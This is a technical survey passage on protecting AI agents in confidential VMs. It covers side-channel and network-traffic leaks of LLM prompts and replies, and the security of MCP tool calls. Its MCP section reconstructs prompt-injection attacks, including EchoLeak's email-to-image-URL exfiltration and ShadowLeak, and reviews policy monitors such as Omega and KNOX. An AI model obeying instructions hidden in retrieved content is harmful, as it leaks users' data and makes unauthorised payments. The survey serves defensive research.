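LeftoverLocals, a 2024 attack on some manufacturers' GPUs, let a program read data that an earlier program had left in local memory, a small working area that the GPU uses during a calculation. The attack often appears alongside timing leaks, although it did not depend on timing or involve a TEE. Some later surveys describe the leftover data as KV cache, but the KV cache is normally kept in the GPU's much larger main memory, so a fix for LeftoverLocals would not protect it.

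### Separate GPUs with shared memory

Renting a whole GPU keeps other customers off it, but other GPUs in the same server may still use the same main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a customer on one GPU could detect a language model running on another. The tests did not use a TEE.

A large model may not fit in a GPU's memory, so some systems keep part of it in main memory and move data back and forth. Each time the GPU writes to main memory, the server has to translate the address, which may require a lookup in tables that are also in main memory. These lookups compete with other GPUs' requests. An attacker detects this by repeatedly reading its own buffer and noting when the reads slow down.

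A victim using the same memory controller (the circuit that manages access to a group of memory modules) added 336 nanoseconds to the normal read time of 845 nanoseconds, while a victim on a different controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. The timing difference disappeared when address translation was turned off and returned when it was turned on again.

The slowdown lasts as long as the model is writing, so an attacker can use it to estimate the length of each answer. The attacker's estimates ranked the answers almost perfectly when the researchers set the lengths (a correlation of 0.99), and less accurately when the model decided when to stop (0.71 to 0.80). Even the better figure includes only runs in which the attacker could tell where one answer ended and the next began, which happened in six of nine attempts on the larger models.

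For some models, the length also showed whether the model had refused a request. This worked on a small model that gave short refusals but not on Mistral-7B, which answered forbidden questions at full length.

The attack needs a steady flow of data from the GPU to main memory, averaging more than about 2 gigabytes a second. A standard production setup, using vLLM with a program that stores the KV cache in main memory, sent data in short bursts, and the attacker did no better than chance.

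Transfers through an ordinary bounce buffer did not produce the signal either. This may help protect the invoice agent, because a CVM sends its GPU traffic through a similar staging buffer. However, the staging buffer was not designed to prevent this attack, and TDX Connect and SEV-TIO would remove it by giving the GPU direct access to the CVM's private memory. That might expose the agent, so researchers should repeat the test on hardware that supports these features.

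Song and colleagues tested two defences. Placing customers on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal, but would give a cloud company less freedom in assigning machines. In the second defence, the victim keeps writing to a fixed 256 megabytes of memory whatever else it is doing. In a test with two workloads of different sizes, this reduced the attacker's accuracy from 96 to 47 per cent, about the same as guessing. They did not measure how much this second defence would slow down a real service.

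### The processor's own caches

Some of the agent's work, including splitting the prompt into tokens, runs on the CPU. If the model also runs there, it starts by looking up each token's row in a large table of the numbers that represent tokens. The processor keeps a copy of that row in its cache, which makes the row quicker to read again. *Spill The Beans* (2025) describes how another program on the same processor can recover tokens without reading the prompt, by checking which rows have become quick to read.

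That attack involves ordinary programs running without a TEE. A CVM does not share its private memory with other customers, so this kind of check is harder for a co-tenant. The host operator is in a stronger position because it controls when the CVM runs and can see which parts of memory the CVM uses. Encryption hides the contents of a row but not the fact that the processor fetched it. TDXRay, a study of Intel TDX, examines how memory accesses reveal prompts from inside a CVM.

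Programmers can defend against this with constant-time code that also reads the same addresses whatever the secret is. For a token table, that means reading every row and keeping only the one needed. If the table has 152,000 rows of 4,000 two-byte numbers, looking up one token means reading about 1.2 gigabytes. A single pass through the table could look up every token in a prompt, but each token of the model's answer would need another pass. At 20 tokens a second, this would add 24 gigabytes of reading every second. Constant-time code is therefore more practical for small, sensitive steps, such as handling the bank login, than for a whole model.

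A dedicated machine keeps co-tenants away from all the shared hardware described above. Its cost depends mostly on how busy it is:

price per hour of use = hourly rent / fraction of time in use

A machine that is in use 10 per cent of the time costs ten times its hourly rent for each hour of useful work. It also doesn't stop the host operator from timing the agent's work.

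## Traffic measurements: packet sizes, timing and destinations

An observer can time the invoice agent without sharing its hardware or having an account on the same service. Anyone on the network path, such as an internet provider, a Wi-Fi administrator or the host operator, can record each packet's size, time, direction and destination, even though TLS encrypts the text.

### What encryption leaves visible

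TLS normally adds the same number of bytes to every message it encrypts. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the rule as

size of ciphertext = size of plaintext + C

where C is a constant. Most services stream a reply to the user token by token. If each token travels in its own encrypted message, the sizes of the messages reveal the lengths of the tokens.

Suppose the agent replies "The account number differs" and every message carries 90 bytes of overhead. An observer sees messages of 93, 98, 97 and 98 bytes. Subtracting 90 from each gives token lengths of 3, 8, 7 and 8 characters, counting spaces. Many phrases fit those four lengths, but far fewer sensible replies fit a sequence of several hundred. In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky trained a language model to reconstruct plausible replies from such sequences.

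The gaps between messages show how fast the model generates text. This speed depends on the model and the text, and a cached prompt shortens the wait for the first token.

Moving the model into a TEE does not change these signals. The confidential virtual machine (CVM) encrypts the reply in private memory, then passes it to the host's network card in messages of the same size and at much the same times as an ordinary server would. Disguising the pattern takes extra software, which has to run inside the CVM because the host operator would otherwise see the traffic before it is disguised.

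### The rhythm of an invoice

When an agent calls a tool, it stops writing, waits for the tool and then continues, which gives its traffic a timing pattern that plain conversation lacks. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded several examples in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*. A web search produced one burst of traffic during retrieval and another during the summary. An agent that drew diagrams sent a text description, called an outside service, paused for a long time and then triggered several small requests from the user's browser. Image generation ended with a large download. Traffic from a conversation without tools was fairly even.

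The table shows how one run of the invoice agent might look, with invented figures.

| Seconds | Connection | Traffic | What an observer might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Laptop to agent | 2 MB | The clerk has uploaded a document |
| 1–6 | None | Silence | The model is reading |
| 6–7 | Agent and search engine | 1 KB out, 60 KB back | The agent is checking something |
| 8–9 | Agent and supplier's website | 2 KB out, 400 KB back | The invoice comes from this supplier |
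| 9–12 | None | Silence | The model is deciding |
| 12–13 | Agent and bank | 3 KB out, 1 KB back | The agent has made a payment |
| 13–15 | Agent to laptop | 40 small messages, 50 milliseconds apart | The reply is a short confirmation |

If the agent refused to pay, there would be no connection to the bank. The company's internet provider sees only the traffic to and from the laptop. The host operator sees every row and the agent's disk reads.

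### Recognising a topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They wrote 100 versions of a question about it and sent each up to 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They added random spaces to the prompts so that caching would not distort the timing, and recorded only the sizes of the encrypted messages and the times between them.

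They then trained three kinds of classifier and tested them on 20 phrasings that had not appeared in training. The study's main score summarises precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about money laundering) over all levels of recall (the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 100 per cent, and guessing scores about 50 per cent.

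The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2 per cent, on Amazon's Nova Lite, and 100 per cent, on Mistral Large. The paper's text reports 17 models above 98 per cent, but its results table shows only 13 at or above that level. Message sizes usually mattered most. On Mistral Large, sizes alone gave 100 per cent, while timing alone gave at most 64.3 per cent. Timing alone scored no higher than 85.4 per cent on any model.

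McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI dealt with the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied. All the scores for the 28 models predate these fixes, so they describe the services as they were in 2025.

### Why a rare topic causes false alarms

A classifier that does well on a balanced test can be almost useless if the topic is rare. Let r be its recall, f the share of unrelated conversations it wrongly flags, and N the number of unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. Then

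precision = r / (r + f × N)

Suppose r is 50 per cent and f is 1 per cent. If half of all conversations are on the topic, N is 1 and precision is 98 per cent. If only about one conversation in 10,000 is on the topic, precision falls to 0.5 per cent, which means 200 false alarms for every correct alarm.

McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 other conversations for every target conversation. For 17 of the 28 models, projected precision remained 100 per cent when the eavesdropper identified 5 to 20 per cent of the target conversations. For eight of them, it was still 100 per cent at 50 per cent recall.

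These perfect scores depend on a small test. For four models, the projected precision at 50 per cent recall is 10.5 per cent, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated conversations. That number is a fifth of the Quora questions, so a score of 100 per cent probably means that the test produced no false alarms among that many conversations. By a common statistical rule, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 2,340, which would reduce precision at 20 per cent recall to 1.5 per cent. McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading the projection conservatively.

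An eavesdropper can improve precision by watching the same person repeatedly. In the example with r at 50 per cent and f at 1 per cent, suppose the classifier flags two conversations by one user. If its errors are independent and the user discussed the topic in both conversations or in neither, precision rises from 0.5 per cent to 20 per cent.

Rarity does little to protect the invoice agent, because an observer who knows the agent's task has few possibilities to choose from. If the agent queries one invoice in five, N is 4, and the same classifier would identify queried invoices with 93 per cent precision.

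### From topics to text

In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover whole conversations from services that already had some protection. They examined seven common ways of building an application on a language model and found full defences in only one. Padding requires changes to the streaming software, so few companies besides the largest vendors had added it. Many services sent several tokens in each message, but sending many at once makes the text appear in jumps, which users dislike.

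The attacker first uses the same application as an ordinary customer and records many conversations along with the traffic they produce. When a victim's traffic arrives, the attacker finds the most similar recordings and has a language model write a reply that fits both the subject and the observed sizes. Another model then guesses the prompt and refines the guess over several rounds.

In medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70 per cent of the information in each conversation. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if the reconstruction was at least 50 per cent similar in meaning to the original. That is a loose standard for an invoice, because a reconstruction could correctly describe a dispute over a late delivery and still get the supplier's account number wrong.

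### Recognising an agent

Zhang, Deng and colleagues used traffic to identify which agent a person was using. They chose 50 of the most popular custom agents on ChatGPT and wrote 150 prompts for each, designed to make the agent use its special functions. Their system, AgentPrint, divides each traffic recording into 1,800 time slots, counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction, and gives the counts to a neural network.

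They report an F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the 50 agents, was 0.866 when the user chose one of the 50 and the observer saw all the browser's traffic, including connections to other companies' sites. It was 0.824 when the observer saw only the connection to ChatGPT. When the test included agents that the classifier had not been trained to identify, the scores were 0.848 with all traffic and 0.812 with only the ChatGPT connection. The classifier most easily recognised agents that called unusual outside services, and it often confused agents that mostly wrote text.

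The researchers then tested whether a person's choice of agents would reveal their occupation. The correct occupational category was among the top three guesses 73.9 per cent of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and 58.9 per cent of the time across all 923 occupations in the study.

For 49 real people, the correct occupation was among the top three guesses 69.1 per cent of the time. In a survey, they chose and ranked the agents they would use at work, and the researchers added errors to imitate imperfect identification. Nobody captured these people's traffic. Managers, technologists and clerical or service workers made up 33 of the 49, so always guessing those three categories would have been right 67 per cent of the time. The first guess is better evidence because it was correct 46.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.5 per cent for always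 guessing "manager".

AgentPrint needs traffic recordings of every agent it is meant to recognise. An outsider could collect these for a public agent, but not easily for a company's in-house agent. The host operator could collect them more easily, because it can watch the invoice agent for months and could submit its own invoices to see what traffic they cause.

### Recognising models and shared tasks

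*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) provides a common set of recordings for testing such attacks. The set includes 60,000 exchanges between a user and a model, with 60 prompts repeated 100 times on each of 10 models. The prompts fall into six categories, such as summarising, coding and mathematics. Another part of the set records teams of two to five agents working on ten types of task, including bargaining, fixing software and analysing contracts.

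The accuracies in the paper's abstract and introduction are higher than those in its detailed results.

| What the observer infers | Guessing | Abstract and introduction | Detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 10 models is answering | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
| Which of 6 categories the prompt belongs to | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Which of 10 tasks a team of agents is doing | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3 to 86.0% |

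The number of team runs also differs. The abstract gives 2,838 successful runs, but the description of the method gives 4,070, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain the gap. The better figure is 3,970 because it accounts for failed runs and lost recordings, and it fits the design, which allowed at most 4,500 runs (150 tasks, two ways of organising the team and 15 repetitions). The detailed accuracies are also safer to use than the headline ones because the researchers show how they obtained them.

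Bursts, meaning unbroken runs of packets in one direction, were the best clue to the model. Using bursts alone identified it 94.2 per cent of the time, compared with 86.3 per cent for all the other measurements together. For each model, the smallest burst in a reply was nearly always the same size, and the ten models had eight different sizes. The researchers did not identify the cause, but a field as simple as the model's name in every message could produce this pattern. If so, a provider could remove part of the fingerprint by making such fields the same length across models.

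After removing every measurement of bytes, the researchers could still identify a team of agents' task from the order and timing of its traffic 54.0 to 58.7 per cent of the time. When they watched only one agent in a team, they identified the task 66.5 per cent of the time if all the agents communicated directly, and 78 per cent if a central planner coordinated them. But a classifier trained on one kind of team was right only 52 per cent of the time on the other.

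Several conditions made the observer's job easier than it would be on the internet. The researchers downloaded the models and ran them on their own server, although the paper's title refers to cloud services. The agents in the team experiments all used one small model on that server, so their traffic never crossed a busy public network. The classifier chose from a complete list of possible answers. It also received recordings already cut at the start and end of each exchange, whereas a real observer would have to separate overlapping requests. The benchmark is therefore more useful for comparing attacks and defences than for predicting how often an attack on the invoice agent would succeed.

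### What the list of sites reveals

When an agent searches the web, its destinations may reveal more than its packet sizes. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that answer a question by reading many websites, visiting 70 to 140 domains per request. The study's observer can see the domain names, from address lookups or the opening of a TLS connection, but not the individual pages or the search terms.

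To recover a prompt, the attacker runs a similar agent on known prompts and records the sites it visits. The attacker then gives a language model a few of these examples and the victim's list of sites, and the model guesses the victim's prompt. Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 score each guess from 0 to 1 on several aspects. On the 20 prompts in the main test, the guesses averaged 0.77 for the prompt's purpose, 0.735 for the type of source it called for and 0.52 for its exact meaning. On a harder set of prompts, the score for purpose fell to 0.585. Adding the times of the visits did not consistently improve the scores.

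The researchers also took profiles of artificial people from an existing dataset that lists 32 traits per person, such as age, religion and employment. An agent then researched questions for these people over seven sessions. The attack recovered up to 19 traits per person with a score above 0.7, but more often 12 to 14. Some high scores may owe little to the traffic. Veteran status scored 0.90, for example, but an attacker could often be right by assuming that a person is not a veteran. The questions also deliberately reflected five of each person's traits, although the attack recovered some of the others.

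These agents ran on the user's own equipment, which kept the prompts away from a model provider but did not hide which sites the agents contacted. A CVM does not hide them either. The invoice agent makes fewer visits, but one connection to a small supplier's website may be enough to identify the supplier.

Destinations are not always this clear, because many unrelated services share the same content-delivery networks and a relay can have an innocuous name (Canale and Soulis, 2026, *Detecting Shadow AI*). Canale and Soulis also argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that makes similar connections and runs similar commands. In their tests on a Windows computer, two detection rules based only on behaviour wrongly flagged every twin. The invoice run in the table could equally come from conventional accounting software, but that ambiguity would give the company little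 protection, because the observer would still learn whom it paid and when.

### Disguising the traffic

A service can pad its messages, group tokens into batches, send dummy packets or delay its replies. An agent can also visit fewer sites or hide its real work among decoys. The table gives measured results where available. The topic scores come from McDonald and Bar Or's tests on versions of GPT-4o mini, where these defences worked less well than on most models.

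| Defence | Cost | Leakage before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random padding to each message | Extra bytes; no figure given | Topic score 97.5%, then 92.9% |
| Send tokens in batches of five | Text arrives less smoothly; no figure given | Topic score 98.2%, then 94.8% |
| Insert dummy packets | Two to three times the traffic | Topic score 98.1%, then 93.3% |
| Add instructions around the prompt | No figure given | Model identified 93.2% of the time, then 69.5% |
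| Run five decoy research questions | About six times the research work | Score for purpose 0.77, then 0.565 |
| Use a tenth of the websites | Report quality almost unchanged (8.55, then 8.54) | Score for purpose 0.77, then 0.61 |

The seemingly small drops in topic score may matter more for a rare topic. Before any fix, the attack on Microsoft's version of GPT-4o mini had a topic score of 93.4 per cent, but its projected precision was only 2.3 per cent at 10 per cent recall when other conversations outnumbered those on the topic by 10,000 to 1. McDonald and Bar Or therefore judge that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current attacks. NetEcho's results are a reason for caution, because an attacker who knows the application and its subject can recover more than a topic.

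Padding every message to the same size would hide token lengths completely, but the observer could still count and time the messages. The protection from batching depends on how many tokens are sent together. Alibaba's models sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and the scores for identifying the topic were still at least 99 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 at a time, and the score was 83.5 per cent.

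The strongest way to disguise traffic is to send packets of one size at a fixed rate, whether or not there is data to send. Suppose the agent answers every invoice with 20 packets a second of 128 bytes each for a full minute. Each answer would then take about 154 kilobytes, which is 30 times as much as a 40-packet confirmation but still less than a typical photograph. The delay is a bigger problem than the extra data, since the clerk would wait a minute for every answer.

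The invoice agent could avoid most of this by not streaming its replies. A clerk does not need to watch a payment confirmation appear word by word, so the agent could pad the finished reply to a standard length and send it at a set time. This would protect the connection to the laptop but not the connections to the supplier and the bank.

A relay, such as a virtual private network (VPN), can hide those destinations. The VPN connection has to start inside the CVM, or the host operator will see the destinations before they are hidden. Jeong and colleagues consider VPNs and anonymity networks the only robust protection for research agents, and their attack assumes that the user has neither. But a relay moves some of the trust to whoever runs it. In the 2026 USENIX Security version of the study, Jeong and colleagues include VPNs among the possible observers. Packet sizes and timing also remain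 visible through a relay, and Zhang, Deng and colleagues note that encrypted traffic can reveal which websites people visit even through a VPN or the anonymity network Tor. None of these studies measured the overhead of a relay for an agent.

Decoys suit searches better than payments. The agent could hide which supplier it needs by looking up ten, but it cannot send false payment orders to the bank. It could instead collect the day's payments and send them together at a fixed hour in a message of standard size. The traffic would then reveal to the host that the agent contacts the bank every day, but not which invoices it had approved.

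## Prototypes and benchmarks for protected tool calls

To pay an invoice, the agent must send an instruction out of its CVM to a program that someone else runs. An observer can see from the traffic that it sent one, but a wrong instruction costs the company money. Since late 2025, several research groups have built prototypes that check an agent's tool calls or protect the messages around them.

### One payment, step by step

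The invoice agent reaches its tools over MCP, which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The current version came out on 28 July 2026, according to *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook*. It drops the opening handshake and the session that earlier versions used (Model Context Protocol's *The 2026-07-28 MCP Specification Release Candidate* lists both changes), so a tool server now handles each request on its own. A payment goes like this:

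1. The MCP client, a program inside the CVM, asks each tool server what tools it offers and copies the descriptions into the model's context.
2. The model reads the invoice and writes a call, such as "transfer" with an account number and an amount.
3. The client puts the call into a message and adds an access token, which shows that the agent may use the tool.
4. The CVM encrypts the message with TLS, and the host's network card sends it.
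5. The tool server decrypts the message, checks the token and instructs the bank.
6. The server returns a result, which the client adds to the model's context.

The TEE's protection ends at step 5, after which whoever runs the tool server can read the account number, the amount and the token. The company cannot attest that server unless the server also runs in a TEE, and a bank's server normally doesn't. At step 6, text from outside enters the CVM, where the model reads it alongside the company's own instructions.

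A gateway may also sit between the agent and the tool server. The sample request in mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* repeats the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway route the call without reading its arguments. But a gateway that terminates the TLS connection still receives the arguments and the token.

### Four ways a call can fail

| Failure | Example | What the agent's TEE does about it | What else can help |
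|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonated server | The agent connects to a fake payment server | Nothing | Checking the server's identity, or attesting it if it has a TEE |
| Altered call or result | A gateway changes the account number | Protects the call only until TLS ends | A signature or authentication code on each message |
| Stolen credential | Someone copies the access token and sends other orders with it | Hides the token from the host, but not from the tool server | Tokens that expire soon and work with one server only |
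| Permitted leak | The agent types contract terms into a web search | Nothing | Rules on what each tool may receive |

Impersonation often starts when someone installs the wrong program. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, read 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73 per cent had users run code straight from GitHub without checking whether anyone had altered it. Attackers also publish packages whose names differ by one letter from those of real servers.

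Credentials are easier to protect if the model never sees them. In the sample request, the token travels in a header, separate from the arguments the model writes. If the client adds the token after the model has finished, a hidden instruction cannot make the model reveal the token, but it can still make the agent use it.

Anyone who holds a copy of such a token can use it. Since June 2025, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification has required clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server cannot obtain one meant for another. The July 2026 version also lets the client check which authorization service issued a reply. Agents that run for days need refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens, and the Agentic AI Foundation expects agents to make refresh tokens more common. A stolen refresh token would harm the company more than a stolen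 access token, because the thief could keep obtaining new access tokens until someone revoked it.

Defences tend to cover one of these failures at a time. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a review of where MCP defences are placed, finds that researchers usually propose defences in isolation, which leaves much of the protocol exposed.

### EchoLeak: a leak through an approved address

EchoLeak, the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is an example of a permitted leak. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which researchers at Aim Security had discovered:

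1. An outsider sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. The wording looked like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's filter for prompt injection missed it.
2. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents.
3. Following the instructions, Copilot put confidential text into the web address of an image in its answer. It wrote the link in a format that the output filter did not remove.
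4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. It allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The Teams service passed the confidential text to the attacker.

The employee did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, a month before Aim Security published it, and said it knew of no attacks on customers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10, the score Microsoft assigned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the US National Vulnerability Database gives 7.5.

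Running Copilot in a TEE, which Reddy and Gujral did not study, would not have stopped any of the four steps. The attacker never read protected memory or changed any code, and an attestation report would have correctly shown that the right version of Copilot was running. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, traces this kind of weakness to mixing data and instructions in one context.

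Similar flaws have appeared since. In ShadowLeak, also from 2025, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's inbox to an outside address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so security software on the user's computer might have missed it. The invoice agent has the same problem because it runs on a rented server, so the company needs a log inside the CVM. In March 2026, another flaw in Copilot allowed information disclosure through injected instructions. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026) gives it a score of 7.1.

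### AttestMCP: what "23 to 41 per cent" measures

Maloyan and Namiot examined the first version of the MCP specification to see whether the protocol itself makes such attacks easier, and they identified three weaknesses. A server declares its own capabilities, and nobody checks them. Results from every server go into the same context, so text from a search tool can influence a call to a bank. Through a feature called sampling, a server can also send a prompt to the client's model and label it as coming from the user. None of the three applications they inspected showed users the difference between these prompts and their own.

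They then ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 of them adapted from two existing benchmarks and 137 written for MCP. The tests used five servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, the same models called the same tools without MCP and received the same injected text.

According to the abstract, MCP raises attack success by 23 to 41 per cent. These figures are differences in percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest rise, 16.6 points.

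| Attack | Success with direct calls | Success over MCP | Rise in percentage points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a retrieved document | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53% |
| Manipulated tool result | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83% |
| One server influences another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211% |
| Prompt sent by a server through sampling | Not possible | 67.2% | – | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100% |

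Overall, attacks succeeded twice as often over MCP. The large rise for attacks between servers makes sense, since MCP sets no boundaries between them. With one compromised server among five, attacks succeeded 78.3 per cent of the time. The same hidden instruction in a document also worked much better over MCP, but the reason is less clear, and no experiment in the paper separates the possible causes. When Maloyan and Namiot compared their results with published ones for the same benchmarks, they found a smaller rise of 7 to 15 points.

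The proposed remedy, AttestMCP, gives each server a certificate listing what it may do, signed by a company such as the maker of the client. Each message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a nonce, and the client labels any prompt that comes from a server. Data can pass from one server to another only with the user's consent. Despite its name, AttestMCP does not use a TEE, and no hardware measures the server's code.

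Maloyan and Namiot report that AttestMCP cut overall attack success from 52.8 to 12.4 per cent and added 8.3 milliseconds to a typical message, or 2.4 once the client had cached the certificate. Two details weaken the security result. The paper reports that the success rate of attacks between servers fell to 8.7 per cent, but elsewhere it gives the same figure for blocking all data flow between servers, a setting in which agents completed only 61.8 per cent of their tasks. When users approved each flow, which is AttestMCP's default, agents completed 87.4 per cent of tasks but attacks succeeded 31.7 per cent of the time. The overall figures are also inconsistent, because any mix of the four attacks that averages 52.8 per cent without AttestMCP would average at least 13.8 per cent with it, not the reported 12.4.

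The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated sampling, the feature with the highest attack rate. The other weaknesses matter more to the invoice agent. AttestMCP would help if someone altered a payment order on its way to a certified server, but Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that it would not help if the server itself were malicious. They did not test AttestMCP against attackers who tried to get around it.

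### Omega: checking each call before it leaves

Omega checks tool calls inside the TEE. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, by Bodea, Misono and colleagues, describes it as a single CVM that holds several agents, with a confidential GPU for the model. AMD's processors can divide a CVM into privilege levels, and Omega uses three. A small monitor has the most privilege. The software that manages storage and the GPU sits at the next level, along with the orchestrator, which starts agents and controls their messages. The agents and the model have the least privilege.

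An agent in Omega has no network access, so it has to send every tool call through the orchestrator. The orchestrator checks the call's destination, function and arguments against a policy that the agent cannot change. It forwards the call if the policy allows it and otherwise returns an error to the agent. Either way, it adds an entry to a tamper-evident log.

For the invoice agent, a policy in simplified form might be

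allow if server = bank's payment server
and function = transfer
and account is on the list of approved suppliers
and amount ≤ $5,000
and number of transfers ≤ 1

where the last condition applies to each invoice. The company that builds the agent can write such a rule with blanks, and the user fills in the values with each request.

Attestation in Omega covers each request as well as the starting image. The user first checks the CVM and the GPU and agrees on an encryption key. For each request, Omega then measures the input, the user's policy and the result, and combines these with stored measurements of the agent's code, the model and any add-on weights. The report therefore shows which model and policy produced an answer. The first checks take 8.3 seconds for the platform and 15.6 for the model, but Omega can reuse the measurements. Measuring an input and output takes about 0.2 seconds.

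Bodea and colleagues verified this protocol with Tamarin, the symbolic tool that Sasaki and colleagues used for PRA-TLS. The proof assumes that CVM and GPU attestation works correctly, so it does not cover the forged reports of TEE.fail.

To test the policies, they adapted *MCPSecBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on MCP. They wrote five attack scenarios with 20 user prompts each and ran them ten times on the open model GPT OSS 120B. The tools were stand-ins that only recorded whether a call was malicious.

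| Attack | Success without a policy | Success with a policy | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send private data to an outsider | 99.5% | 0% | Limits files and recipients |
| Repeat a purchase | 90% | 0% | Limits the number of calls |
| Read a forbidden file | 100% | 0% | Lists the permitted files |
| Use a privileged tool | 99.5% | 0% | Blocks tools that the policy does not list |
| Increase a money transfer | 100% | 0%, if the user refuses | Asks the user to confirm |

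The zeros are not very surprising, because Bodea and colleagues wrote each policy for a known attack. For example, a rule that permits one purchase will always stop a second. They excluded attacks in which a server impersonates another or gives a tool a misleading description. They reasoned that Omega prevents these by attesting servers and tools, but none of the tests attested a real outside service.

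The money transfer is the case closest to the invoice agent's work. The user asks for a transfer of $125, and a hidden instruction adds $1,000. Under its policy, Omega asks the user for permission, so the reported result of zero successful attacks depends on the user refusing. Bodea and colleagues do not report a test with real users.

An agent may also still fail its task when an attack is stopped. GPT OSS 120B made the correct tool call for 99 per cent of prompts without an attack, 71.2 per cent under attack, and 81 per cent under attack with the policy on. The corresponding figures for a smaller DeepSeek model were 76, 18.3 and 27.3 per cent. Nobody tested the policies without an attack, so the results do not show how often they would block legitimate calls.

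A policy check took about 40 milliseconds, less than 2.5 per cent of the model's time per request. Omega took 5 to 20 per cent less time per step than a design with a separate CVM for each agent, but on average 36 per cent more than ordinary containers without confidential computing. The prototype did not yet include the privilege levels or the verified startup. Bodea and colleagues estimated that switching between levels would add at most 0.03 per cent, but the software they tested lacked the hardware barrier meant to keep agents away from the policy check.

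### KNOX: allowing only the planned calls

Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) designed KNOX for regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI systems under supervision before releasing them. It permits only the tool calls in a plan, whereas Omega's rules can permit many different calls.

A planning model reads the user's request before any outside content arrives and lists the tool calls it expects, in order. A second model carries out the plan. Before each call, a monitor inside the TEE checks that

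Hash( proposed call ) = Hash( next planned call )

and blocks the call if the two differ in tool, arguments or position. KNOX also limits the operating-system functions that each tool may use, stops agents that run too long, and has another model judge whether a disclosure complies with privacy law. It records every decision in a chain of hashes, and a single hardware report covers the whole chain, which several regulators can check independently.

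The tests used 400 cases across 40 simulated services, with tools that returned placeholder answers. The monitor blocked every call that departed from the plan and no call that followed it. When an exploited tool acted without making a visible call, the monitor alone stopped 48 per cent of cases, and operating system limits stopped the rest. The privacy judge caught 81.8 to 100 per cent of illegal disclosures, depending on which model carried out the plan. All the checks together added less than 1 per cent to the running time.

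An exact plan is a poor fit for paying invoices because the planner needs the account number and amount before the agent opens the invoice. If the planner reads the invoice to find them, an instruction hidden there can enter the plan. If a clerk types them in, the clerk does most of the work the agent was meant to do. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless calls, because a regulator can learn from how often that happens, but a company paying suppliers would tolerate fewer blocked calls.

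KNOX excludes physical attacks and does not remove side channels. Its hardware report covers the list of permitted operating-system functions but does not directly prove that the CVM installed the corresponding limits.

### Separate compartments on Arm processors

CAEC and AgenTEE protect the connections between an agent's parts. Both use Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, in which a CVM is called a realm. Normally, two realms can exchange data only through memory that the hypervisor can read, so they have to encrypt the data. *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) changes Arm's firmware so that two realms can share a region of memory that neither the hypervisor nor any other realm can access.

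Each realm's owner first checks the other realm's attestation report, which contains an identifier that the hypervisor cannot choose. One realm then offers the region to the realm with that identifier, which must accept the offer before the two can share it. Exchanging data this way took up to 209 times fewer processor cycles than encrypting it. Sharing one copy of a language model between two realms reduced the system's memory use by 17 to 44 per cent.

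CAEC does not check the content of the data that realms exchange. If the supplier's billing agent ran in an attested realm, it could put a false account number in shared memory, and CAEC would speed up the transfer to the invoice agent without detecting that the number was false. Physical attacks, side channels and the security of higher-level protocols are also outside CAEC's scope. Forough and colleagues compare CAEC with six other systems in their survey. Two of the survey's three authors, Kogias and Haddadi, also worked on CAEC.

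*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses CAEC to run an agent on a phone or similar device. It puts the agent, the model and outside companies' applications in separate realms, and each company attests its own realm before sending it any secrets. Some tools therefore run inside a TEE, which is unusual among these systems. A banking application could hide its login credentials from the agent, although it would still have to contact the bank over the internet.

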